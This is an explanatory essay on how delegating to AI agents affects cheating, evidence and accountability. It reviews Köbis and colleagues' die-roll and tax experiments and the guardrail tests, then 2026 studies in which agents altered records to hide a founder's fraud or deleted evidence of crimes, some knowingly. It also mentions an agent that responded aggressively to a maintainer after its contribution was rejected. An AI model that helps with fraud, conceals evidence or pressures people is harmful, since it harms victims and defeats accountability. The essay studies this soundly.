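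Part of the evidence on intent is a file that sets out the AI agent's personality, which included the instruction "Don't stand down" and described the AI agent as a "scientific programming God". If the principal wrote those lines, an aggressive response to rejection was fairly predictable, even if nobody asked for one. But OpenClaw lets an AI agent edit this file, and the principal claimed not to know when some of the lines had appeared. The final version, even if genuine, doesn't show who wrote them. Shambaugh had asked to see the file's history, which might show who added what.

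### What providers keep and what the police ask for

AI agents may instead make wrongdoing easier to prove. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) suggests in passing that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. Its 13 experiments on delegated cheating did not test this.

Asking a hosted AI agent to do something wrong may leave more evidence than asking a colleague. If an employee asks a colleague aloud to file a false expense claim, the only evidence of the request may be their two memories. A request to a hosted AI agent is in writing, with a time and an account attached, and the log may also contain every step the agent took. However, a colleague can go to the police unprompted, while a provider usually discloses its records only when someone asks for them.

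Child sexual abuse is an exception, because the provider starts from an account and investigators do not have to trace the harm back to one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such cases, in the first half of 2026.

Requests from governments are far fewer but growing fast. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received 22 requests for data and 7 requests to preserve data in the second half of 2025.

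| Provider and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

The companies do not always hand over data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed some data for 62 of the 75 content requests and 146 of the 224 non-content requests, but for only 1 of the 10 emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for both content requests it received and for 7 of the 20 others. Both companies report US national security demands separately and only in broad ranges.

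The figures don't show what crimes the police were investigating, whether an AI agent had done anything, or whether anyone went to prison. The growth could mean that more offenders use these services, that more people of all kinds do, or that detectives have learned to ask for the data. The totals are tiny compared with the number of users whom providers catch breaking their rules. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 of those bans on appeal. Many of the bans will have had nothing to do with crime, since the company also closes accounts for using its services from unsupported regions. A ban makes misuse less convenient but doesn't identify the user to anyone, and very few of these bans can have led to a request from the police.

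OpenAI's policy requires a government request to identify the account unambiguously. Detectives who have only a threatening message or a false refund claim may not be able to do so, because they don't know which account produced it. So these records are most useful when the police already have a suspect.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a fraud has been noticed and a record of the instructions raises the chance of proving intent from 0.5 to 0.9. If the thief is anonymous and the police have a 0.05 chance of identifying them, the record raises r from 0.025 to 0.045. If the offender is an employee whose name is on an expense claim, the police already know who it is, and r rises from 0.5 to 0.9. With s at 30, the record increases the expected sanction by 0.6 for the anonymous thief and by 12 for the employee. Köbis and colleagues may therefore be right about expense fraud, and Shambaugh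 may be close to right about anonymous attacks on strangers.

### Chat records in court

Prosecutors used chatbot records in their case against Jonathan Rinderknecht, whom they accused of starting the Palisades fire that killed 12 people in Los Angeles in January 2025. No AI agent was involved in the fire. The prosecution argued that he lit a small fire on New Year's Day that smouldered underground for nearly a week and then flared up in high winds. According to Newsday, investigators interviewed more than 100 of his friends, relatives and acquaintances, and prosecutors introduced records from his phone, email, Uber and OpenAI accounts. One investigator told the jury that he had reviewed thousands of Rinderknecht's conversations with ChatGPT.

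Some of them looked bad for him. While calling the emergency services on the night of the first fire, he asked ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire (Paoletto, *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire*, 2026). Shortly after officers served a search warrant, he asked how to delete all his video messages from iCloud (MCAC, *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use*, 2026). Jurors also heard that he had repeatedly requested images of a city in flames and had sworn at the chatbot when it told him they were too violent (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City*, 2026).

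The chat records do not explain the outcome of the Palisades Fire case. California Insider's *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind* reports that the judge in the first trial told jurors the ChatGPT records and internet searches were not evidence of the central arson claims. That trial ended in June 2026 without a verdict, with jurors split 10–2 for the defence (TechSpot, 2026; Ding and Weber, 2026, *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty*). A second jury convicted Rinderknecht on 20 November. Eastman (2026), in *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial*, reports that jurors then named his testimony as key evidence.

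Rinderknecht's phone location, not his ChatGPT records, placed him at the fire, and prosecutors said it contradicted what he had told investigators about his whereabouts. The chat records were more useful for describing his anger and his behaviour afterwards, but even then they were ambiguous. Either a frightened smoker or an arsonist preparing an excuse might ask about cigarettes and fault. Investigators had ruled out a cigarette as the cause, but Rinderknecht's lawyer said that prosecutors argued for a lighter at the first trial and then put forward a cigarette theory at the retrial.

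An instruction to an AI agent can be much stronger evidence than this. Rinderknecht seems to have used ChatGPT partly as a diary, and jurors have to infer an act from the state of mind a diary shows. A message telling an AI agent to claim refunds for parcels that arrived is part of the offence. If the log also shows the agent submitting the claims, the police have both the instruction and the act in one record. They would still need to prove who typed the instruction, and the defence could argue that someone else had used the account.

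Even a complete and accurate record of an instruction may not show that the person who gave it intended wrongdoing. An honest person might also have told an AI agent to recover as much as possible for last month, as the employee did, or written "you respond, dont ask me". If a provider confirmed that the matplotlib principal sent those last words, that would still not show that the principal wanted an attack on anyone.

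## Guilt, self-image and vague instructions

An instruction such as "recover as much as possible" makes intent hard to prove. The person who types it may also feel less guilty, because they have not explicitly asked for a lie. That could reduce the moral cost (g in the formula), part of which people feel even if nobody catches them.

### How people ease their consciences

*Bad machines corrupt good morals* (Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites meta-analyses of many experiments showing that people generally break ethical rules only as far as they can justify it. An employee who would never invent a client dinner may still round up a taxi fare. So how bad people feel about breaking a rule, and about themselves, depends partly on how good an excuse they have.

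The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people do wrong without feeling that they have broken their own standards. They may describe the act in milder words, tell themselves that the victim deserved it or will hardly notice, or blame somebody else, often a superior who gave the order. A principal gives the orders, and so has to blame whoever carried them out instead. For example, an employee can think of a false expense claim as something the software wrote.

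In 2007 the economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang described how people can also give themselves "moral wiggle room" by not finding out whether their choice harms anyone. In their experiment, one participant chose between taking 6 dollars while a stranger got 1, and taking 5 dollars while the stranger also got 5. About three quarters chose the equal split. In a second version, the screen hid what the stranger would receive, and the 6-dollar option was equally likely to be good or bad for the stranger. Participants could press a button to find out for free, but close to half did not. When the 6-dollar option did hurt the stranger in this version, nearly two thirds of participants took it.

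People who did not press the button could truthfully say they had not known. A principal with plausible deniability has a similar excuse, because they can credibly say they did not ask for the wrongdoing that followed.

Hiring someone can provide that excuse. In three experiments by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), *Self-Interest through Delegation*, principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired human agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals tended to hire the agents who gave away the least, according to the literature review in Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*. By choosing such an agent, a principal can keep more money without having to tell anyone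 to be stingy.

The same review describes an experiment by Gawn and Innes in which some people who would have been generous when choosing directly became less generous when they could delegate. So delegating even to another person makes it morally easier to be selfish. The newer experiments test whether delegating to machines has the same effect, and some of them involve lying, which is closer to fraud than stinginess is.

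### The die-roll task

In the standard laboratory test of small-scale cheating, a participant sees a die roll, reports the result, and earns more for a higher number. In the classic version the roll is private, so researchers can detect cheating only from the group's average. Honest reports of a fair die average 3.5, so a large group that averages 4.5 must include people who lied, though nobody can tell which ones. Köbis and colleagues, who used the task to study delegated cheating, report that behaviour in it predicts fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive selling.

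Their version had ten rolls and paid 1 cent for each point reported. The rolls appeared on the participant's screen, which let the researchers check every report and tends to make people more honest. Everyone saw the same sequence, and reporting it honestly earned 35 cents. Reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents, so the most anyone could gain by cheating was 25 cents.

Study 1 randomly divided 597 people in the United States into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to leave the reporting to a program, and each group instructed it in a different way:

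- **Rules.** Participants stated what the program should report for each of the six possible results. To cheat, they had to enter something like "if the die shows 1, report 6".
- **Training data.** Participants picked one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. One set was honest, one sometimes exaggerated, and one contained only sixes.
- **Goal.** Participants set a dial with seven positions, running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

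None of these programs was an AI agent. The one behind the dial changed numbers at random until they added up to the total for the chosen setting. In Study 2, 801 people did the same tasks, but those in the three delegation groups could report the rolls themselves instead of delegating. The Study 2 figures below cover only the people who delegated and the group that had no program to delegate to.

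| Who reported, and how | Honest participants, both studies | 95% interval, Study 1 | 95% interval, Study 2 | Honest if choices were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | About 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% | Almost none |
| Program, explicit rules | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% | Almost none |
| Program, training data | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% | 33% |
| Program, goal dial | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% | 14% |

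These differences are large for a psychology experiment, and they appeared both in Study 1, where delegation was compulsory, and in Study 2, where it was voluntary. That rules out the simple explanation that the Study 2 result arose only because dishonest people chose to delegate and honest people did not.

### Is vagueness the cause?

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. A person who writes rules has to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit only sets a goal and leaves the method to the program. The employee who tells an AI agent to recover as much as possible for last month does much the same.

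Vague requests to software have also produced false statements outside the laboratory. The researchers mention Rytr, a writing tool that US regulators sanctioned because it turned users' generic guidance into reviews containing specific, false claims. A user could get a false review without asking for one. The case does not show whether any user felt less guilty as a result.

Vagueness does not explain one result in the experiments. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules, even though a rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6" is explicit. The researchers had not expected this. Perhaps giving an instruction to lie feels less dishonest than lying directly. The number of dishonest acts needed to cheat may also matter. Eight of the ten rolls were not sixes, so someone reporting in person had to enter eight false numbers to earn the full 60 cents. Someone writing rules needed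 only five false entries, and someone using the training data or the dial needed only one choice. This could account for some of the fall in honesty, but not for the gap between the training data and the dial, since each took one choice.

The scoring exaggerates the effect of the dial. A participant counted as honest only at the "maximize accuracy" end, so anyone who stopped one position short counted as a partial cheat. If the positions were evenly spaced, that step was worth about 4 cents. People who turned the dial at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time, almost exactly the honesty rate in the experiment.

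The people who used the dial do not seem to have set it at random. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose maximum profit. That is at least 28% of everyone who used the dial, twice what random choice would produce. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest.

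Participants may also have taken the dial as permission. It offered "maximize profit" as an ordinary setting, and a reasonable person might conclude that the researchers did not mind. Changing the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" did not change the results, but the new labels still made profit look like a legitimate choice. If this explanation is right, the finding is still worrying, because commercial software with a setting for maximum refunds would give its users the same impression.

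Asking people how they felt is the most direct way to test the moral-cost explanation. Köbis and colleagues asked about guilt and responsibility at the end of each study but found no clear interpretation of the answers. The idea that vague instructions reduce guilt is therefore an inference from what people did.

Participants in Study 2 were no more likely to delegate when they had the training data or the dial, although the researchers had predicted they would be. The share who delegated was 53% when they had to write rules, 51% when they could choose training data and 50% when they could set the dial. It seems people will use a vague interface to cheat if they have one, but do not delegate in order to get one. This suggests that the design of the software matters more than any general wish to delegate dishonest work to a machine.

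The die-roll task involves almost no effort or danger, and the researchers announced no penalty. If participants expected none, the cost formula predicts that they would cheat whenever they valued the gain above the moral cost. On this reading, most people put the moral cost of typing in false numbers above 25 cents, and many of them put the moral cost of turning the dial below 25 cents. This partly answers the question the Dunedin study raised about people whose conscience normally keeps them from considering a crime at all. Some people who would be honest if they acted themselves do cheat when the request is vague enough, at least for a few cents.

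### Asking a machine and asking a person

Studies 1 and 2 compared delegating to a program with acting alone. Neither study had participants delegate to another person, so they could not show whether people request more wrongdoing from a machine than from a person.

In Study 3, 390 people did the die-roll task themselves and wrote two sets of instructions in their own words, one for a human agent and one for a chatbot. Afterwards they stated what they had wanted each agent to report. By that measure, about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, with no evidence that people asked for more of it from the chatbot. Independent raters, who did not know which instructions were for the human and which were for the chatbot, saw no difference either.

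The 25% rate of cheating with ordinary-language instructions matters because people now instruct most AI agents this way. It is the same as the rate with explicit rules and far below the 85% for the dial. People can be as vague as they like in ordinary language, so if vagueness alone explained the cheating, the rate should have been higher. Perhaps writing a sentence from scratch forces people to think about what they are asking for in a way that setting a dial does not.

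Some participants do seem to have used vague wording. The raters classed 40% of the instructions as requests to cheat, while the writers admitted to only 25%. Most of the gap came from partial cheating, which the raters saw in 25% of instructions and the writers in 10%. Some writers may have understated what they wanted. Others may have written instructions that sounded innocent to them but less so to a stranger, as an employee might by writing "recover as much as possible".

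Study 3 may have found no difference between chatbot and human agents partly because of its design. Each participant wrote instructions for both, and someone who had just asked one for honest reports may have felt awkward asking the other to cheat. The human agents were also anonymous strangers recruited online. An employee who asks a colleague to falsify a claim has to face that colleague the next morning, and the experiment removed this deterrent. The study therefore does not rule out that people in an office might ask an AI agent for things they would not ask of a colleague.

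Study 4 replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay a 35% tax on it, which went to the Red Cross. They again wrote instructions for a human agent and for a chatbot. The researchers removed suspected bots and people whose instructions made no sense, which left 695 participants.

This time, participants wanted the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent to declare 85.0%, a statistically significant but small difference. For every dollar earned, the Red Cross would lose about 5.3 cents in tax through the human agent and 6.0 cents through the chatbot. Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points of tax compliance add up to a lot of money across a country, if the gap persists outside the laboratory. Raters who compared the two sets of instructions again found no clear difference.

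A smaller study in the paper's supplement more closely resembles Hamman and colleagues' work. Principals gave no instructions and picked a human or machine agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, but were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. So the preference for cheating through machines was clearest when principals did not have to give instructions.

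Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". She adds that it can lead people to request behaviour they would not engage in themselves or, potentially, ask of other people. The experiments support the claim about what people would do themselves much better than the claim about what they would ask of others.

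AI agents could increase the total amount of cheating even if people ask machines and humans for equal amounts of it. Hiring a human agent takes time and money, so most people planning a small fraud have had to carry it out alone. An AI agent is cheap and always available, and the experiments suggest that people cheat more through a delegate than by themselves. The total also depends on whether the delegate obeys, and humans and machines differ far more in their obedience than in how much cheating people ask of them.

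However, 74% of participants in each of Studies 3 and 4 said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it. People have little reason to delegate a task that takes a few minutes, and they might feel differently about expenses or tax returns.

### Handing over a hard choice

Two other studies examined whether people use AI to shed responsibility. Neither involved dishonesty, so they are better evidence about the psychology of delegation than about crime.

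Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked 800 participants, mostly students, to choose between donating 5 dollars for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and donating 7 dollars for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers made the donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and others could delegate it to another participant. Of those offered the AI, 17% delegated, compared with 6.75% of those offered a person. In a second study, with more than 4,800 people in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

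Both options helped children, and participants earned nothing either way. By delegating, people avoided the burden of a difficult choice, and those who found the choice harder delegated more often. The study doesn't show that anyone would use an AI to avoid admitting to themselves that they were stealing.

The reasons participants gave suggest how people justify delegating. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would make a better decision, compared with 4% of those who delegated to a person. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked, so they had little basis for this belief. Only 19% of those who chose the AI said they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 44% of those who chose a person. However, the percentages for those who chose a person are based on only about 27 answers.

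The second study tested whether people talk themselves into such beliefs. Some participants made a real decision, and others imagined making one. When the available delegate was an AI, people rated AI's ability to make moral decisions at 2.81 out of 5 if the decision was real and 2.63 if it was imaginary. When the available delegate was a person, they rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from prior enthusiasm for AI. People who could use the excuse seem to have thought slightly more highly of AI, although the difference was only 0.18 points.

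Trusting an AI's judgment would be a better excuse in a grey area than for an invented client dinner, where it is weak. For example, an employee might let an AI agent decide whether a meal with an old friend who once bought something from the company counts as a business expense. The employee can then believe, more or less sincerely, that the software can apply the rules correctly.

*Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025) studied selfishness directly with a dictator game, in which one participant divides money, here 10 dollars, between themselves and a recipient who has no say. The person dividing the money could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by sending the recipient a payment code. About 35% of participants did this, even though it made the experiment much longer, and they gave significantly less than those who did not.

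People who involve an AI may differ from those who don't, so this comparison alone cannot show that ChatGPT made anyone less generous. But the participants most likely to involve it were the prosocial ones, who would normally give more. Gawn and Innes found something similar with human delegates. People with a stronger conscience may have more reason to delegate because they have more discomfort to avoid. Tontrup and Sprigman also ran a version in which an ordinary computer program replaced ChatGPT, to separate the effect of holding an AI responsible from the effect of having any intermediary. Participants who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were more likely to involve it.

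### When machines make people fairer

However, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl reported in 2018 that people in their experiments were reluctant to let a machine do a task that affected a third party. Gogoll and Uhl suggested that people may simply dislike using machines in moral matters, since neither doubts about the machine's usefulness nor a lack of trust in it explained the reluctance.

This conflicts less with the donation study than it seems to, because even in the second study by Hüholt and Szech, 72% of those offered an AI kept the decision for themselves. People can dislike handing moral decisions to a machine and dislike handing them to a stranger even more. They may also have grown more used to the idea of a machine making such decisions since 2018, when hardly anyone had talked to a capable chatbot.

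Experiments on cooperation are harder to reconcile with this argument. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, found that people programmed self-driving cars to cooperate more than they would have when driving themselves. The experiments had 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). The researchers' explanation is that programming a machine makes the immediate, selfish reward less noticeable. For example, a driver is tempted by a gap in the traffic that someone setting up the car at home doesn't see.

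Fernández Domingos and colleagues found more cooperation when people had programs play for them in a game about avoiding a shared loss. Six players each started with 40 units of money and could put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost everything. Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played for themselves, compared with 13 of 15 when each person chose one of five programs to play for them and 7 of 8 when people set up their own program.

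With so few groups, chance could explain the difference. Three fewer successes among the 15 would have erased it. The comparison group, in which people played for themselves, also came from an earlier experiment. Still, the proposed explanation is sensible. A program sticks to the plan and does not stop contributing in anger when another player gives nothing.

People may not need a machine to become fairer. In another study by de Melo, which Fernández Domingos and colleagues review, people became just as fair when they only had to state in advance what they would do in every possible situation. Yet the participants who wrote rules in the die-roll task also stated their choices in advance, and they became less honest.

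One possible explanation for both results is that planning ahead makes people better at pursuing their own interests. In the game with the common pot, players benefit from cooperating. A player who contributes a fair share of 20 units to a successful group keeps 20, while one who gives nothing to a group that fails keeps 4 on average. In the die-roll task, nobody gains from honesty. An AI agent would then make people more likely to cooperate or to cheat, depending on which benefits them.

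Newer results are close to the reverse of what this account predicts. RC Trust (2026), a German research centre, describes the first results of a programme by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis that covers four games and should eventually involve 3,200 participants. People who delegated to AI gave more in the dictator game, where generosity earns nothing, but cooperated less in the other three games, including the stag hunt, where both players do best if both cooperate. The increase in giving also conflicts with the ChatGPT study, in which people who involved the AI gave less.

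The two dictator games differed in ways that might matter. Participants who involved ChatGPT had chosen to do so and used it only to carry out the transfer, while those in the newer programme set rules, goals or training data, or wrote a prompt. In the newer programme, people were also more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing themselves. This suggests that many of them cared about the money, regardless of how delegating affected their consciences.

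The experiments so far do not show that delegating to machines makes people generally more or less selfish. Lying differs from selfishness because keeping all 10 dollars in a dictator game breaks no rule, while reporting a die roll of 3 as a 6 is false. The evidence more clearly suggests that delegation increases dishonesty, though most of it comes from one research group and the clearest result depends on a particular kind of interface.

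### A few cents and no police

The 400-dollar dinner involves far more money than the 25 cents in the experiments. With more to gain, more people might cheat without any help, so delegation would make less difference. But a large fraud is harder to excuse than a small one, and a vague instruction might no longer be enough of an excuse. We cannot tell from the experiments which effect is stronger, or from the known links between the die-roll task and real misconduct such as fare-dodging, because those links concern people who report the rolls themselves.

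The experiments also do not measure how much delegation lowers the moral cost of cheating, because they count how many people cheat, not how much each person values a clear conscience. In the worked example, delegation reduces g from 3 to 2, which raises the highest risk the thief will accept by 1/30, or about three percentage points. A small rise in the chance of getting caught would cancel that out, but a larger fall in g would be harder to offset.

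The participants also had little reason to fear punishment. In the tax task they kept whatever they did not declare, and nobody audited them, although many versions of this game include random audits. Köbis and colleagues asked participants in Study 1 how much they had feared punishment, but did not vary the chance of detection in any of the four main studies. Their results therefore do not show how many of the people who turned the dial towards profit would still have done so if they had faced a one-in-five chance of losing their pay.

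Fear of getting caught may have contributed to the result. The rolls appeared on the screen, so participants could have suspected that the researchers would check them. A false number typed next to a visible roll is an obvious lie, while a dial setting is easier to explain away, both to a researcher and to oneself. If participants saw it this way, honesty fell partly because cheating seemed less risky, and not only because it felt less wrong. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling some participants that they would audit every report, typed or delegated, and that anyone whose numbers were too high would lose the money. If people still cheated more with the dial than by typing, fear of getting caught would be a much less likely explanation.

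## Human helpers who refuse or report, and machines that comply

A request to cheat helps the requester only if a person or machine carries it out. An AI agent may file a false expense claim that a human assistant might refuse to file. When people in the experiments wrote instructions in their own words, they asked machines for little or no more cheating than they asked of other people, but the machines did far more of what they were asked than the human helpers did.

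### What an accomplice costs

A helper usually wants a share of the gain, may make a mistake that exposes everyone, and can demand more money later, knowing that the principal can hardly complain to the police. Helpers may also inform the police themselves. If each independently has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three helpers and 40% with ten.

Competition authorities exploit this weakness. Under a policy that the US Department of Justice adopted in 1993, only the first firm in a price-fixing cartel to confess can avoid prosecution, so each member has a reason to confess before the others do. The European Union has a similar scheme. In 2016 the European Commission fined four truck makers about 2.9 billion euros for a 14-year cartel. A fifth, MAN, escaped a fine of about 1.2 billion euros because it had revealed the cartel.

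The economist Nathan Miller estimated in 2009 that the American policy had reduced the rate of cartel formation by 59% and raised the rate of detection by 62%. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so he inferred both figures from changes in the number of discoveries over time.

Prosecutors cannot use leniency to persuade an AI agent to cooperate, because it faces no fine or prison sentence. Its records may still help convict the principal, but only once somebody becomes suspicious.

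Colleagues who know about wrongdoing but didn't join in have less to gain by reporting it and may have a lot to lose. *Whistleblowing in financial practice* lists retaliation, harassment and job loss among the consequences that deter people from reporting. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. They conclude that reporting programmes will work better if they pay whistleblowers, protect them and let them stay anonymous. So how much a human helper raises p, the chance of punishment, depends partly on rules that employers and governments can change.

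### Paid to obey

To compare human and machine obedience, Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people as human agents for the die-roll task. Each received instructions from four principals and reported ten rolls for each. For one of the four, chosen at random, the human agent earned 5 cents for every report that matched what the principal wanted, up to 50 cents, so refusing to cheat cost them money. GPT-4 received the same instructions, along with a description of the task and of what the principal stood to earn. In the tax task, 869 human agents could earn up to a dollar for declaring the income that the principal wanted.

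Human agents and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions at least 90% of the time. The table shows how often they cheated fully when the principal wanted them to.

| Who received the instructions | Die-roll task | Tax task |
|---|---|---|
| Human agents | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-4, in the comparison with human agents | 93% | 61% |
| GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a separate test of models | 98% each | More than 58% each |
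| Llama 3.3, in the same separate test | 79% | More than 58% |

The percentages for human agents and GPT-4 in the first two rows come from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The researchers also gave human agents the instructions that principals had written for a chatbot, and gave GPT-4 those written for people, without revealing the switch. GPT-4 still complied and many of the human agents still refused, so the wording of the requests does not explain the gap.

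The tax results are less flattering to people than the table suggests. In a working-paper version of the study, Köbis and colleagues also give the share who cheated partially. When the principal wanted to declare nothing, the human agents declared the full income in 35% of cases, and so did GPT-4. Human agents hid part of the income in 39% of cases and all of it in 26%, while GPT-4 hid part in 4% and all in 61%. So people refused outright no more often than GPT-4, but they hid less income when they complied. Some may have been compromising between their bonus and their conscience. Others may have guessed wrong about what the principal wanted, because the instruction was vague.

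The researchers' explanation for the overall gap is that a person who carries out a dishonest request bears a moral burden, which the payment may not offset, while software bears none. A principal could offer more than 50 cents to overcome a helper's reluctance, but the dishonesty would then cost the principal more.

Each person who refuses to help also becomes a witness to the plan. A principal who keeps asking strangers until one agrees to cheat fully will meet 1.4 refusals on average if 42% agree, as in the die-roll task, and 2.8 if 26% agree, as in the tax task. With GPT-4, which complied 93% of the time, the average is below 0.1. Köbis and colleagues ran every instruction several times because a model's answers vary, so a principal whose request is refused can put it to the same model again and may get a different answer. If a fraud needs three separate helpers and each decides independently,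 the chance that all of them agree is about 7% at the human rate for die rolls and 80% at GPT-4's.

These sums overstate the difficulty of finding human accomplices, because the human agents were strangers. Someone planning a fraud would approach a relative or an old friend, and would probably gauge their willingness before asking. An AI agent provides an obedient helper to people who have no such relative or friend.

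### Telling a model not to cheat

A company that offers its staff an AI agent can add its own guardrail. Köbis and colleagues tested three one-sentence guardrails: a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting the die roll is dishonest, and the strictest, a ban on misreporting under any circumstances. They placed each sentence either in the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users do not normally see, or at the end of the principal's own message, for six combinations in all. The table shows which models then gave mostly honest reports when asked to cheat fully.

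| Sentence added | In the system prompt | At the end of the principal's message |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | GPT-4 only | GPT-4 only |
| Misreporting the roll is dishonest | GPT-4 only | GPT-4 only |
| Explicit ban on misreporting | GPT-4 only | All four models |

GPT-4 was the oldest of the four models, and the researchers do not know why the newer ones responded less. They suggest that developers may have trained the newer models more heavily to please users.

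Averaged across models, the ban at the end of the message cut the odds of full cheating to about 0.8% of their previous level. A model that had fully cheated 95% of the time would then do so about 13% of the time. The ban again worked best in the tax task. The two milder sentences, when placed at the end of the message, also produced mostly honest returns from every model except Llama 3.3. The reminder that misreporting income is dishonest had no detectable effect when it was in the system prompt.

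The best guardrail is also the least convenient, because somebody has to anticipate each kind of cheating and write a ban for it. A dishonest principal will not type one. An employer could have its expenses software add the ban to every request automatically, but a thief who uses an open-weight model at home controls the whole prompt and can leave it out.

### What AI agents did in 2026

All four models are old, and none was working as an AI agent with files and email accounts. Tests from 2026 are closer to how people use AI agents now.

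In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) built a simulated laptop belonging to Marcus, the fictional founder of a start-up that is closing down. The company has about $217,000 left in the bank. Marcus has paid himself a $35,000 consulting fee and wants to tell investors that there is $180,000 to share out. His lawyer has told him in writing to send nothing until she has approved the figure.

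In one run, the AI agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, sent the notice to all 11 investors and, when one queried the sum, drafted a friendly reply that left out the payment. Marcus then said the line recording his fee in the accounts was outdated and confusing, and the agent replaced it with a generic reserve. It refused only when Marcus asked it to rewrite the board minutes to imply that the directors had approved the fee. By then he had most of what he needed. He never had to mention fraud, and each request could have come from an honest founder with untidy files.

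The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted the runs in which the AI agent created or changed company records in a way that could hide evidence.

| Model | Runs with altered records, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 |
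| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 |

That is 119 of 260 runs, or 46%. The researchers were looking for a situation in which models would fail, so the figure doesn't estimate how often AI agents help with fraud in general. They refined the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so a model's low score may only mean that nobody found a version in which it would fail. Most of the researchers also work at Anthropic or did the study on its fellowship programme, and Anthropic's models did well. With 20 runs, even a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The study also didn't test human assistants for comparison, and an office assistant whom Marcus asked to tidy up a spreadsheet might have missed the fraud too.

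*I must delete the evidence (2026)* describes a more direct test, in which a chief executive tells an AI agent to suppress evidence of fraud and violent crime. GLM 4.7 obeyed in all ten runs, DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in nine, Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight, and Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok-4 in half. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.2 refused every time.

OpenAI's slightly later models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, altered Marcus's records in most runs. They may be more compliant than GPT-5.2, but the difference between the two scenarios is another likely reason. The chief executive's order was plainly criminal, whereas Marcus split his fraud into routine tasks. Lynch and colleagues conclude that models in their tests generally went along with harmful requests because they failed to recognise the harm. That doesn't explain every case, since several models in the chief executive's company wrote in their reasoning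 that they were covering up fraud and violence, and then did it. Better fraud detection would help when models miss the harm, but would do little when they recognise it and comply anyway.

Ordinary workplace pressure can have a similar effect. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as purchasing chatbots for a company subject to a regulation. Financial incentives, demands from managers, pressure from employees and news of how others had fared each produced many violations. Under identical conditions, the most compliant model followed the regulation 46 percentage points more often than the least compliant. Some models treated the regulation as binding however it was worded, while others broke it when the penalty was low or the wording did not sound like a command. Putting the regulation in the system prompt was not enough alone to make a chatbot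 obey it, much as Köbis and colleagues found with older models.

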